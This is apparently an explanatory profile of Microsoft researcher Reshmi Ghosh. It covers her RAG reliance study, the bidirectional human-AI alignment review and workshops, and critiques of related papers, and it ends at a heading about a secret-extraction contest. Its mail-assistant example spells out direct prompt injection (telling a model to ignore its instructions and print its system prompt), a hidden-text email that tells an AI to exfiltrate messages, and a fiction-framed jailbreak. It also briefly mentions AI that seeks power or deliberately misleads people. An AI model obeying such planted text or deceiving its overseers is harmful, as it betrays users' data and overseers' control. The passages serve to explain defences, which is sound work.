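# Reshmi Ghosh on bidirectional human-AI alignment and the security of language models

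## Reshmi Ghosh's career and the problems she works on

Reshmi Ghosh is a Senior Applied Scientist at Microsoft who works on protecting the company's Copilot assistants from people who try to subvert them. Outside the company, she appears mainly as a contributor to three collaborative projects. She co-led one of the teams behind a 2024 review of 411 papers, which proposed "bidirectional human-AI alignment," the view that alignment covers both fitting AI to people and helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. She helped organize a 2025 workshop on that idea. She also co-wrote the report on a 2024 contest in which teams defended secrets held by language models and tried to extract other teams' secrets. She trained in civil engineering, and her first research was on the electricity grid.

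### From the power grid to Copilot

Ghosh earned her first degree at the University of Mumbai in 2016, followed by two master's degrees and, in October 2021, a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Her doctoral research applied deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities, to planning power grids when solar output, wind output and demand all vary with the weather. The slides *Reconstruction of multidecadal historical hourly demand data*, by Ghosh, Craig and Matthews, define a reliable power system as one that serves demand in every hour of the year. Testing a future grid against that standard requires decades of hourly demand records, which the organizations that balance the American grid do not have.

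In *Reconstruction of Long-Term Historical Electricity Demand Data*, Ghosh, Craig and colleagues (2021) tried to fill the gap by training a neural network on some 43,800 hourly records of temperature and demand from 2015 to 2019, then using it to estimate demand from 1980 to 2014. For Dallas, the network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in data held back from training, compared with 73 percent for a simpler regression. It did worse in winter, accounting for 48 percent of the variation. A separate winter model raised that to 76 percent, and a separate summer model reached 94 percent. All the held-back data came from 2015, so the estimates for the 35 reconstructed years were largely untested.

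This paper and *Topic Segmentation in the Wild* were workshop papers at two of the leading machine-learning conferences, though an older version of Ghosh's website lists them as accepted to ICML 2021 and NeurIPS 2022. Her résumé places the first in ICML's workshop on climate change. *Topic Segmentation in the Wild*, which Ghosh wrote with Kamath and other colleagues, examined how well methods for dividing text by topic carry over to chats. It was a poster in a NeurIPS workshop on efficient language processing.

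She joined Microsoft in October 2021 through a two-year program that rotates new researchers among product teams. In her first posting, she built software to detect anomalies in Azure's cloud services. In her second, she worked on models that predict which command a Word or PowerPoint user will want next. She then joined the task force that delivered the company's first generative AI product of this kind; the first Microsoft 365 Copilots date from early 2023. In the staff profile *Reshmi Ghosh*, Microsoft describes her as leading the effort to research safeguards against jailbreaks and put them into its products, chiefly the chat Copilot for business users. Microsoft lists her there as an Applied Scientist, but on her current website, which includes work from 2025, she gives her title as Senior Applied Scientist.

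Her more recent research relates to her job. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explore vulnerabilities in systems that use a language model to improve the prompts of AI applications. The paper appeared in the main proceedings of EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics.

### An assistant that reads the mail

The problems Ghosh now works on are easiest to see in an example. An office worker might ask an AI assistant with access to her mailbox what the caterer quoted for Friday's lunch.

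The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Before the worker asks a question, the developer gives the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to answer briefly and to keep one customer's data from another. The model's training data did not include the caterer's email, so the software around the model searches the mailbox and adds the messages most likely to be relevant to the model's input, along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it means the model need not answer from its training alone. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a related line of work that extends RAG to agents, which are systems that also call software tools, search the web and plan over several steps. The office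 assistant becomes an agent once it can send the caterer a reply.

Aligning such an assistant means getting it to act on the goals and values of the people it serves or affects. The worker wants the right price, and her colleagues, whose messages are also in the mailbox, want their confidences kept. Developers pursue some of this through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what that training was meant to prevent. For example, the worker would be jailbreaking her assistant if she got it to write a convincing fraudulent invoice by presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

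Prompt injection is text written to make a model disregard its developer's instructions or reveal private data. In direct injection, the user types the text, for instance by telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and print its system prompt. In indirect injection, a third party places the text in material that the model will retrieve, so the user, who is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim. For example, someone posing as the caterer could send an email with a line in white type on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to copy the week's messages into a web link. The worker doesn't see the line, but when she asks about lunch, the search retrieves the email and the line enters the model's input beside the developer's instructions. The model receives all of it as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority.

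In 2025 the security group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this sort in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click", meaning that the victim need not open or click on anything. The official US vulnerability database lists it as "AI command injection". *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, cites the Aim Labs disclosure, and *CAITLYN* (2026) cites the database entry.

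### Supplied text against stored knowledge

An injected email can do harm only if the model gives weight to the text it retrieves. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) studied how much weight models give such text compared with what they learned in training. The experiment used factual questions and tested no attacks. Ghosh and colleagues presented the work that November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), including Ghosh, had released a longer account in June, *From RAGs to rich parameters*.

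The researchers tested two small models whose internals can be inspected, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. They gave each model unfinished factual sentences from a set of 1,209, such as "Eavan Boland was born in" (Dublin). In one condition, the model received only the sentence and had to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its parameters during training. In the other, it first received five passages of about twenty words on the subject. GPT-4 wrote the passages for the experiment, and software confirmed that the answer occurred in them exactly once.

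"Dublin" is the right answer wherever the model got it, so the answers alone would not reveal their source. The researchers therefore measured what happened inside the model in three ways.

The first was causal tracing. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal states. They ran it again with random noise added to part of the input, which lowers the probability of the right answer, and then repeated the noisy run with a single recorded state put back. The "indirect effect" of that state is a subtraction:

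IE = P(answer, noisy run with the state restored) − P(answer, noisy run)

A large value means the state matters to the answer. Earlier researchers had found large values at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject, here the end of "Boland", and inferred that the model uses its stored knowledge there. When Ghosh and colleagues added the passages, the average effect at that token fell about tenfold in LLaMA-2 and about 35-fold in Phi-2.

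The other two measures concern attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model predicts its next word from its state at the last token of the input, so the researchers measured how much the subject contributed to that state. With the passages present, the subject's contribution dropped from 9.0 to 5.6 in LLaMA-2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. The answer word in the passages contributed more than the subject did, 7.1 in LLaMA-2 and 20.9 in Phi-2. These averages cover only the top 5 percent of contributions, because most layers contributed almost nothing. The researchers then blocked attention from the subject to the last token. With the passages present, this lowered the probability of the right answer by less than 5 percent in both models. They call the pattern a "shortcut", meaning that the models took the answer from the supplied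 text and made little use of what they had stored.

Some of the numbers differ between the two versions of the study. In June, Wadhwa and colleagues reported a fivefold drop in the tracing measure for LLaMA-2, from 0.2 to 0.0375, on 50 prompts. They kept the sample small because tracing long inputs took hours. The October paper reports the tenfold drop and refers to more than 1,200 samples. The results of the blocking experiment are harder to reconcile. In October the team reported losses of 20 and 25 percent from blocking the subject when no passages were present. In June they had reported the same two figures for blocking the answer word inside the passages, and losses without passages of 95 percent for LLaMA-2 and nearly 60 percent for Phi-2. They do not explain the change. In both versions the subject matters much less once the answer is in the text, so the direction of the result seems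 reliable even if its size does not.

The experiment's design raises a more serious doubt. In the example that Wadhwa and colleagues print, the prompt instructs the model to complete the sentence "given the context information and not prior knowledge". A model that relies on the context may be following that instruction, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a built-in preference for context. The tracing comparison was also uneven, because the researchers added noise only to the subject in the first condition but to the subject and all five passages in the second. The extra noise may account for some of the drop. The passages also always contained the right answer, so neither model was tested on a false statement that contradicted a fact it had learned in training. That test would be the most informative about a planted email.

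The authors acknowledge other limits. Their passages were short, clean and synthetic, whereas real search results are noisy. They tried a real retrieval system with Wikipedia documents but dropped it because it made the measurements too hard to control. They left larger models, longer texts and models tuned to follow instructions for later work. Other researchers have since shown that models do not always rely on retrieved text. *ReDeEP*, a 2025 ICLR conference paper by Sun, Zang and colleagues, starts from the observation that models using RAG can contradict the retrieved text even when it is accurate and relevant.

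Ghosh also co-authored a later paper on questions whose answers are spread over several documents, as when the caterer's price is in one email and the number of guests in another. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) gave 240 such questions to six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared each model's written reasoning with the steps the question required. After faulty items were discarded, human annotators labeled 1,080 responses. The most persistent error was using more documents than the question needed, and it was most frequent in the dataset with many distracting paragraphs. They report that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct reasoning. This fits poorly with another of their results: on the hardest dataset, DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately, but its reasoning was correct much less often. They also tested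 whether a language model could replace the human annotators, but it agreed with their error labels 50 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, which is too low for that purpose.

### Her own views and her share in joint work

There appears to be no published interview or essay in which Ghosh sets out her own position on alignment or prompt injection. The nearest thing is a sentence in her Microsoft profile about studying the security risks of deployed language models and the "brittleness" of generative AI. The talks she lists from 2022 dealt with compressing large models and with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Reconstruction of Multidecadel Historical Hourly Demand Data*, a recorded talk by Ghosh, Matthews and Craig (2021), is about electricity. A video page from her time in the rotation program, Rumble's *Dr. Reshmi Ghosh, Ph.D*, has a biography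 but no transcript.

The evidence for her views therefore has to come from her papers, almost all of which are joint work. A claim in a joint paper can be attributed to her in particular only where a source names her for it. Her place in a list of authors is weak evidence of what she did. She is first of nine on the October version of the RAG study and fourth on the June version, where three researchers at the University of Massachusetts share the lead. Her address is the contact address on *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, but that doesn't show who designed the study or labeled the responses.

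## The review of 411 papers and the two directions of alignment

The review that proposed bidirectional human-AI alignment came out in June 2024. Its 24 authors complained that researchers used "alignment" loosely. Many papers were unclear about which values they studied, or referred to aligning AI with "humans" without specifying which humans. The authors also objected that most research treated alignment as static, assuming that a system aligned once would stay aligned, and as one-way, with only the AI adjusting. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) made the same case in *Position* at NeurIPS.

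Two earlier experiments support the second objection. In 2020, Hua Shen, who led the review, and Ting-Hao Huang found that explanations of an AI's decisions did not help people spot its errors, even though developers considered the explanations effective. Other researchers found that AI writing assistance changed how people thought about writing, how they went about it and how well they did it. An assistant designed around how people wrote without it would therefore be out of date soon after they began using it.

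*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) also supports the complaint about definitions. The researchers analyzed their own set of 172 papers and found the definitions diverse and often shallow. Some papers treated alignment as coordinating the numerical objectives of people and machines. Others named a broad goal with no indication of how to reach it, and a few gave no definition. The researchers had screened for papers that attempted a definition, so the wider literature is probably vaguer still. They too defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

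An appendix to the 2024 review lists what each author did, so Ghosh's part is easier to identify than in most of her joint work. Shen, then at the University of Michigan, started the project, coded every paper and drafted the first version of the framework. Tiffany Knearem of Google led the team for human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs for that use. Ghosh led the team for natural language processing (NLP) and machine learning. She prepared its weekly meetings, filtered papers, coded some of them, contributed ideas to the framework and the future research agenda, and helped write the section on evaluating AI systems. The appendix credits Shen, Knearem and several others, but not Ghosh, with designing the categories used in the coding.

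### From 34,213 records to 411 papers

A systematic review finds, filters and codes papers by stated rules. The team began with 34,213 records, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024. Nearly all came from three online archives that hold the proceedings of the main conferences in HCI, NLP and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The team then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as which human values researchers had tried to align models with, or how interfaces could help people and AI collaborate.

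The keyword step would be hard to repeat from the published description. According to the appendix, a paper passed if its title or abstract contained at least one keyword, and the list includes "model", "human", "algorithm" and "evaluation". Most papers at a machine-learning conference would pass that test, yet only 6 percent of the records did. The team presumably required some combination of terms that the appendix does not describe.

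Shen read the abstract and introduction of all 411 papers, and twelve colleagues divided the same papers among them, so two people coded each one. They marked sentences that answered any of the six questions, gave them short labels, and grouped the labels into the framework. Once the framework was final, two people independently recorded which parts of it each paper investigated, and they agreed 78 percent of the time.

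This figure is raw agreement, which includes agreement by luck. A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If half the papers deal with a topic and each coder answers "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50 percent of papers by guessing. Observed agreement of 0.78 then gives a kappa of 0.56, which is moderate. If only a tenth of the papers deal with the topic, two coders who each said "yes" to a random tenth would agree on 82 percent of papers (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly by both saying "no". Agreement of 0.78 would then be worse than guessing, with a kappa of −0.22.

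The team reported a single figure for the whole exercise, and kappa cannot be calculated from that alone. This matters most for the review's main findings, which concern topics that few papers cover. On such topics, two coders can agree most of the time without reliably recognizing the papers that do cover them.

### Two directions and four questions

The framework has two directions. Aligning AI to humans means using human values and instructions to train, steer and customize AI. Aligning humans to AI covers how people and societies change their thinking and behavior in response to AI. The team's definition of this second direction includes learning to criticize AI and to decide when not to rely on it, so it does not mean that people must conform to machines.

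Each direction has two research questions, and a student who uses an AI writing assistant for her essays can illustrate all four.

The first is which values matter and how people specify them. The student may want clear prose that still sounds like her, and her university wants honest use of sources. She can state her wishes explicitly, by rating suggestions or telling the assistant what she dislikes, but she also reveals them implicitly through her edits. If she deletes every semicolon the assistant adds, a developer could infer that she dislikes them.

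The second is how developers build those values into the system. They might pay people to rank pairs of edited paragraphs and train the model on the rankings. They might instead add written principles to the prompt without changing the model, or adapt a copy of the model to the student's earlier essays. They then have to evaluate the result by asking readers to judge the edits or by running an automatic test.

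The framework's third question is how the student comes to understand and criticize the assistant. She needs to know that it can invent a reference that looks real. An explanation of why it changed a sentence may help her judge the change, and experience should teach her which kinds of suggestions to check.

The last question is how people and societies change their behavior. The student may stop writing first drafts and edit the assistant's instead. Her university may rewrite its rules on authorship or return to in-person exams. These changes alter what she and her teachers want from the assistant, which in turn changes the answer to the first question. This feedback loop is the team's main reason for studying the two directions together.

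### Why values, and which ones

Alignment could aim at a person's instructions, intentions or preferences, but the team chose values. The student's essay shows why this matters. If she asks for a more convincing argument, an assistant that follows her instruction literally could make up a statistic. An assistant that follows her intention would avoid this if she wants an honest essay, but not if she means to deceive her examiner. An assistant trained on her preferences could learn to flatter her, because she keeps the suggestions that come with praise.

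A goal stated in terms of values can rule out all of these. The team defines this goal as AI systems doing what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". It draws on earlier arguments, including a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that an autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it to help them without putting them at risk.

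Individuals and societies define values differently, so the team recommends pluralism. Developers should stop searching for one true moral theory and combine the views of different groups fairly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can become collective decisions. This is not yet a procedure that developers could follow. Kenneth Arrow, whose book the team cites for the idea, is best known for proving that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

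To classify the values in the papers, the team adapted a theory by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable goals or conduct that holds across situations and guides how people choose and judge. His theory has ten types of value in four groups. The team preferred it to alternatives such as moral foundations theory because psychologists have applied it in many cultures, it covers both individuals and groups, and NLP researchers already used it. They then collected the values named in the 411 papers, matched them to Schwartz's types, and added a fifth group for those that didn't fit. The adapted classification has 12 types and 69 example values.

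| Group | Types of value | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Privacy, curiosity, a varied life |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Capability, influence, wealth |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Health, respect for tradition, politeness |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Honesty, loyalty, equality |
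| Desired values for AI tools (added by the team) | Usability, human-likeness | Accessibility, transparency, autonomy |

The matching showed that researchers name values inconsistently. Papers used both "capability" and "competence" for the same value, and some studied a value through its opposite, for example by measuring bias to learn about fairness. Some of the 69 values had received little or no research, and the team singles out loyalty and protection of the environment.

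The added group does not fit well with the moral definition of the goal. The team lists convenience and low cost under usability. People want both from a tool, but an assistant can have both without doing anything that anyone morally ought to do. Including them makes the taxonomy a better description of what researchers study, but almost any work on making AI useful now counts as work on values.

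According to Schwartz's theory, people also rank their values, and the ranking determines what they do when two values conflict. The team warns that models trained on pooled human preferences may adopt the majority's ranking and neglect that of marginalized groups.

### What few papers studied

The team found that most papers on aligning AI to humans relied on explicit feedback such as ratings, rankings and written principles. Few inferred values from implicit signals like the student's deleted semicolons, and few used simulated feedback. Researchers had also given little attention to adjusting a model during use rather than during training.

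NLP and machine-learning researchers mostly had people rate or rank outputs, or give feedback in words, and used the results as training data. HCI researchers collected a wider range of signals, including sketches and users' locations, but used them to understand people's behavior. As a result, much of what people express when they use AI was not reaching those who train it.

The section Ghosh helped write covers evaluation. It separates evaluation that involves people, who judge a system's output alone or together with a language model, from automatic evaluation, which includes standard tests, simulated users and statistical comparisons between a model's outputs and human data. The team found far less evaluation involving people. Ghosh's later work on multi-document questions gives a reason for concern about this imbalance, because a language model proved a poor substitute for human annotators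 in that work.

Many papers on aligning humans to AI were about explaining particular AI decisions, but few were about teaching AI literacy, the general ability to understand, use and criticize AI. The student might get a good explanation of why the assistant moved a comma and still not know that it makes up references. Audits for ethical problems and effects on society also received little study.

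Most papers on collaboration assumed that AI was an assistant less capable than the person using it. The team wrote in 2024 that this might change, though AI still lagged behind people in many tasks. It now lags in far fewer, so the lack of research on working with AI of equal or greater ability is a more serious gap than when the team identified it.

### Three challenges

From these gaps the team derived three challenges for later research, ordered from near-term to long-term, with work in both directions on each.

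The nearest problem, which they call the "specification game", is to state what people want precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Developers would need ways to turn varied evidence of people's values, including free-form descriptions and sensor recordings, into something a model can train on. Designers would build interfaces that draw out wishes people find hard to express. The writing assistant might ask the student whether she wants her argument tightened or only her grammar corrected, and then check its guess about what she wants against the edits she keeps.

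The next is co-evolution. Human values and AI systems both change, so developers have to update a model without undoing its existing alignment. The team suggests forecasting how human values will develop so that systems can be ready in advance. This is their least developed proposal, as they give no method for making or checking such forecasts. Their suggestions for people are more practical and include interfaces that let users request step-by-step justifications and tools that let groups verify an AI's output together.

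The last, "safeguarding co-adaptation", concerns AI that takes harmful intermediate steps toward its goals, such as acquiring power, or that deliberately misleads people. The team recommends that developers use modular designs and override controls that let an operator stop or redirect a system. They also propose checking a model's honesty by comparing its answers with its internal activity, much as a polygraph does with bodily signals. The comparison is unfortunate, because psychologists widely doubt that polygraphs can detect lies. The team recommends that people who supervise AI have training in simulated emergencies, dashboards that flag unusual behavior, and automated monitors for deployments too large to watch by hand.

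The team did not test any of these proposals. Their evidence shows which topics have had little research, but the proposals for filling those gaps are their own judgment.

### What the counts can support

A count of papers measures what researchers chose to study and publish. Implicit feedback may be rare in the corpus because researchers neglected a promising method, because they tried it and got poor results, or because the companies that hold records of user behavior do not publish what they do with them. The count does not show which explanation is correct, and only the first supports the recommendation to do more.

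Some gaps may come from where the team looked. They searched computing conferences, and their machine-learning list includes ICLR and NeurIPS but not ICML, which is of similar standing. Studies of AI literacy often appear in education journals, and studies of effects on society appear in the social sciences, so a shortage of such papers at computing conferences is weak evidence of a shortage overall. The team acknowledges that both its members and the papers came mainly from computing. This objection applies less to the finding about human and automatic evaluation, since both kinds of work appear at the conferences they searched.

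The team narrowed the corpus further by concentrating on English and on models that work with text, and by excluding speech, video, robots, games and accessibility. A framework meant to serve plural human values therefore rests mostly on research in one language. The team expects its categories to apply to other kinds of AI but did not test this.

Given Ghosh's job, the most striking exclusion is NLP papers on adversarial attack and defense, which the criteria list with translation, sentiment analysis and other specialized tasks. The exclusion was incomplete, since the team's example of safety research is a study showing that further training can remove a model's safeguards even when the user does not intend it. But the criteria kept out most research on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the framework has no category for people who supply input to subvert a system. It treats what people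 tell an AI as evidence of what they value, an assumption that fails for an email planted by an attacker.

The corpus also ends in January 2024, and later work addresses the original complaint more than the particular gaps. McKinlay and colleagues published in September 2025, but their database search stopped at November 2023. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a workshop proposal from December 2025, Shen and Pataranutaporn still call for moving beyond models of alignment that only adapt AI to human values. Shen led the original review, so the proposal shows that she has kept her position but is not independent support for it.

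*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) reports what participants in another workshop saw as the barriers to better alignment in human-AI collaboration. They most often named a lack of theory about how people and AI interact, made worse by how fast the systems change. They also said AI is difficult to study in real use, where problems appear that tests of the model alone had not revealed. People who attend such a workshop are more likely than most to think its subject is neglected. None of these three publications counts papers from after January 2024, so they don't show whether researchers now pay more attention to implicit feedback, human evaluation and AI literacy.

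## The 2025 workshop and the debate over aligning humans to AI

Ten months after the review appeared, its leaders took the idea to two conferences in the same week. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a Workshop on Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Singapore on April 28, 2025. CHI, the largest HCI conference, opened in Yokohama two days earlier and included a discussion group on the same subject. Ghosh helped organize the workshop and co-wrote the paper that introduced the discussion group.

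### Two meetings and their successors

ICLR lists fifteen organizers for the full-day workshop, with Shen first and Ghosh third, but doesn't give their roles. Ghosh includes both events among her 2025 papers, also without describing her role. Five of the organizers, including Ghosh, co-wrote the position paper that later grew out of the review, so the workshop was partly the review team's project.

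The organizers' summary, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* by Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), describes alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI adapt to each other. It lists reinforcement learning, interactive learning (in which a model learns from people as they use it) and multi-task learning as techniques that could drive this process. The organizers also wanted to discuss how to specify values, how to adjust a model after its main training, how to evaluate alignment in real time and what alignment means for different populations.

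All three named techniques change the AI. The summary mentions no comparable methods for changing what people know or do, such as courses in AI literacy, although the review describes that direction as the neglected one. The choice of invited speakers partly made up for this. Been Kim, who gave *Keynote 1* (2025), studies how to explain what models have learned in terms that people understand, which bears directly on aligning humans to AI. Dan Bohus, who gave *Keynote 5* (2025), works on systems that converse with people in physical surroundings.

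Shen and Pataranutaporn report that the workshop received more than 100 submissions, which is a measure of interest in the subject. They also report that the CHI group drew more than 100 people and filled its room.

CHI calls such a discussion a special interest group. Ghosh and her co-authors introduced the group in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and set it three tasks: to outline emerging areas of research, to propose a blueprint of goals and challenges, and to create a shared platform for people from HCI, AI and the social sciences. HCI researchers had few such opportunities before then. The earlier alignment workshops that Shen and Pataranutaporn mention, on pluralism, human feedback and the internal representations of models, all took place at machine-learning conferences in 2024.

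Shen continued the series with other collaborators. In December 2025 she gave a NeurIPS tutorial with Mitchell Gordon, Adam Kalai and Yoshua Bengio. *Human-AI Alignment* by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), the tutorial's outline, covers preferences, morals, alignment methods, oversight and extreme risks. The title does not include the word "bidirectional", and most of the listed talks are about the AI side of alignment. A second workshop on bidirectional alignment was planned for CHI in Barcelona in April 2026, with eleven organizers who did not include Ghosh. In the three-hour program, groups were to map out problems and then draft short position papers.

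*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* came out of a workshop that other researchers held on related questions over two days in September 2025. It brought together 70 people from 43 institutions in eight countries. The organizers surveyed participants in advance to choose topics, then drew their findings from the second day's discussions and written summaries. The findings are therefore informed opinion, like those of any such workshop.

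### From review to position paper

In December 2025, NeurIPS, a major conference, published a revised version of the review in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. This version has 21 authors, three fewer than the 2024 text, and Ghosh is again the third author.

Shen and colleagues build on the review's complaint about loose definitions by asking researchers to state what they mean by alignment, so that different fields can work together, and to include both directions in the definition. The evidence still comes from the review, and the paper still ends with three challenges. In 2024 they used the framework chiefly to organize the literature and point out gaps in it. The main change in 2025 is that they recommend it to the whole field as a better way to think about alignment. They also describe the gaps more broadly, as a shortage of work on long-term interaction, modeling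 human values and mutual understanding. In a smaller change, the abstract now refers to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" AI.

The review alone does not give the recommendation enough support. A count of papers can show that researchers neglect AI literacy, but someone could accept this and still prefer to call the subject education. Defining alignment to include model training, school courses and changes in social norms may also make the word even vaguer. But a single term keeps attention on the feedback between people and AI, which developers could miss if they leave users' habits to education researchers. Whether that benefit is worth the loss of precision depends on how strong the feedback is, which the review did not measure.

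### Who has to adjust

The phrase "aligning humans to AI" can sound like a demand that people conform to machines, since aligning one thing to another usually means changing the first to fit the second. It also raises a question of responsibility, because if users have to align too, a company whose product misleads them could reply that they should have learned to use it properly.

*User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) raises the worry about responsibility in a related context. It examines how people try to correct biased and discriminatory statements by AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship or romance. The paper warns that leaving this work to users may let platforms and developers evade their obligation to reduce bias. Long exposure to biased statements can also make them seem normal to users, and someone who relies on a companion emotionally may benefit more from relying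 on it less than from trying to improve it. The paper also notes that some users are malicious. Giving users control of the safeguards would let these people try to make the system worse, whereas a developer that keeps control can apply the safeguards consistently.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) argues that users should help shape an AI's values, but it acknowledges the same risk. Many users lack the time, ability or desire to keep negotiating with a system, so the paper recommends that participation be optional and that systems ask for it only when it is likely to matter. It says designers and the companies that deploy AI should remain responsible for harms, default settings and built-in biases. Users should be able to object or withdraw "without being made responsible for fixing systems they did not build".

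Ghosh and her co-authors can answer the charge of conformity with their definition, under which aligning to AI includes criticizing it, intervening in it and declining to rely on it. If the student with the writing assistant discovers that it invents references and stops using it for citations, she has aligned to AI in their sense, even though she now follows its suggestions less. The definition answers the literal reading of "aligning humans to AI", but the position paper's abstract is more open to the objection because it describes the aim as supporting adaptation to "rapidly advancing AI technologies". This wording treats the pace of the technology as given and implies that people must catch up.

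The definition is weaker on responsibility because it lists abilities that people should have but does not specify which failures a developer must prevent before asking anything of users. The student and millions of others can learn to check every reference, but the developer could spare them much of that effort by making the assistant verify references itself. Both remedies count as alignment under the framework, and a company would have an obvious reason to prefer leaving the checking to its customers.

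Prompt injection shows the limits of user adaptation. No amount of AI literacy would help the office worker notice the hidden line in the caterer's email, so the people who build and run the assistant have to provide the protection. The framework is consistent with this conclusion but does not imply it, so the authors' reply is incomplete without a rule like the one in *Co-Constructing Alignment*.

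Such a rule would be easier to enforce if someone measured who does the work of noticing and correcting misalignment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) refers to research on this "repair burden" and on how people and AI share it. In the student's case, a researcher could count how many false references she catches, how many the assistant catches and how many reach her teacher. If her share grew with each new version of the assistant, the developer would be passing its work on to her.

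### What later studies did with the idea

Some later papers cite bidirectional alignment only as background. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which is about improving a model's instructions while building up a set of test cases, mentions the idea in its survey of related work. The same passage discusses "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for how people's standards change as they look at a model's outputs. The student might decide that she dislikes short sentences only after her assistant has produced a page of them. Criteria drift supports the framework's premise that people's wishes change during use, but the evidence comes from Shankar and colleagues.

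*Rationalize* (2026) makes more use of bidirectional alignment. It says the traditional division of labor in data analysis, in which machines compute and people interpret the results, is breaking down. It borrows a list of four roles that people now play: exploring data, investigating particular questions, teaching the model through feedback and judging its results. The paper uses bidirectional alignment to describe how people and AI adapt to each other across these roles, and concludes that such alignment is mainly about how they share and revise their reasoning. This use of the concept to interpret a problem would work equally well if the framework's empirical claims were wrong.

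*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* argues that testing a model by itself cannot establish whether a system is aligned in use, and it offers a rubric for judging deployed systems. Evaluators can use the rubric to check for bidirectional alignment, which one item covers fully and another in part. The paper's example of failure is a system that cannot keep track of a particular user's circumstances over a long interaction, a problem it says a test called CURATe has documented in leading models. That example concerns whether the AI keeps up with the person, so a system could pass on this point while its user learned nothing about its weaknesses.

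The idea's proponents had not yet settled how to measure adaptation by both humans and AI. Shen and Pataranutaporn list this among the topics for the 2026 workshop, asking how to do it "both technically and socially".

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) offers one kind of measurement, from stories that people wrote in turns with four language models. The researchers represented each turn as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and compared turns by cosine similarity:

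cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On average, a person's turn was closer to that person's previous turn than to the model's. The difference was 0.012 (standard error 0.004, p = .005), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.020. For the models, the corresponding difference was 0.005 and not statistically significant (p = .131).

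So the writers stayed slightly closer to their own writing than to the model's, which counts against the idea that the models simply led them. But the effect is very small, and similarity is a poor measure of influence, since two turns may resemble each other because both are about the same lighthouse keeper. "Alignment" in this study also means similarity of content, whereas the framework covers values, understanding and lasting changes in behavior. A writer who copied the model without thinking could get the same score as one who adopted a good idea after weighing it.

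*Co-Alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing whether mutual adaptation works better than adaptation by the AI alone. It introduces Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), a method in which both partners adjust during a joint task. BiCA succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent for the baseline, which cut the failure rate by about half. The ways of communicating that the partners developed outperformed handcrafted ones by 84 percent. Robustness in conditions unlike those of training rose by 23 percent. The paper describes this as a gain in safety, though safety also depends on what a system does when it is working well.

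BiCA limits how far behavior can change by means of a "KL budget". The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a new pattern of behavior P departs from an old one Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

If a partner that at first turned left half the time now turns left 60 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If it now turns left 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.37. A budget of 0.1 would allow the smaller change and rule out the larger. The authors accept that such a cap does not settle how much influence an AI should have over human thinking.

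The experiment used simulated partners as surrogates for people, which seriously limits any claim about human adaptation. Simulated partners do not get tired or resent being steered, and two programs may settle on a code that no person could learn. The authors say that future work should use human subjects. So far, the result shows only that two adaptive programs can cooperate better than a less adaptive pair, which is a much weaker claim than their conclusion that it challenges one-way alignment.

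A test with people would also need more than two conditions. Researchers could give some students an assistant that adapts to them, teach others how the assistant fails, do both for a third group and neither for a fourth. If Y is the share of false references that a group keeps out of its essays, the quantity of interest is:

Y(both) − Y(adaptive assistant only) − Y(teaching only) + Y(neither)

A positive result would mean that each kind of adaptation makes the other more effective, which would be a strong reason to study them together. If the result were near zero, both might still be worth doing, but separate groups could study them without losing much.

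## The 2024 contest in protecting a language model's secret

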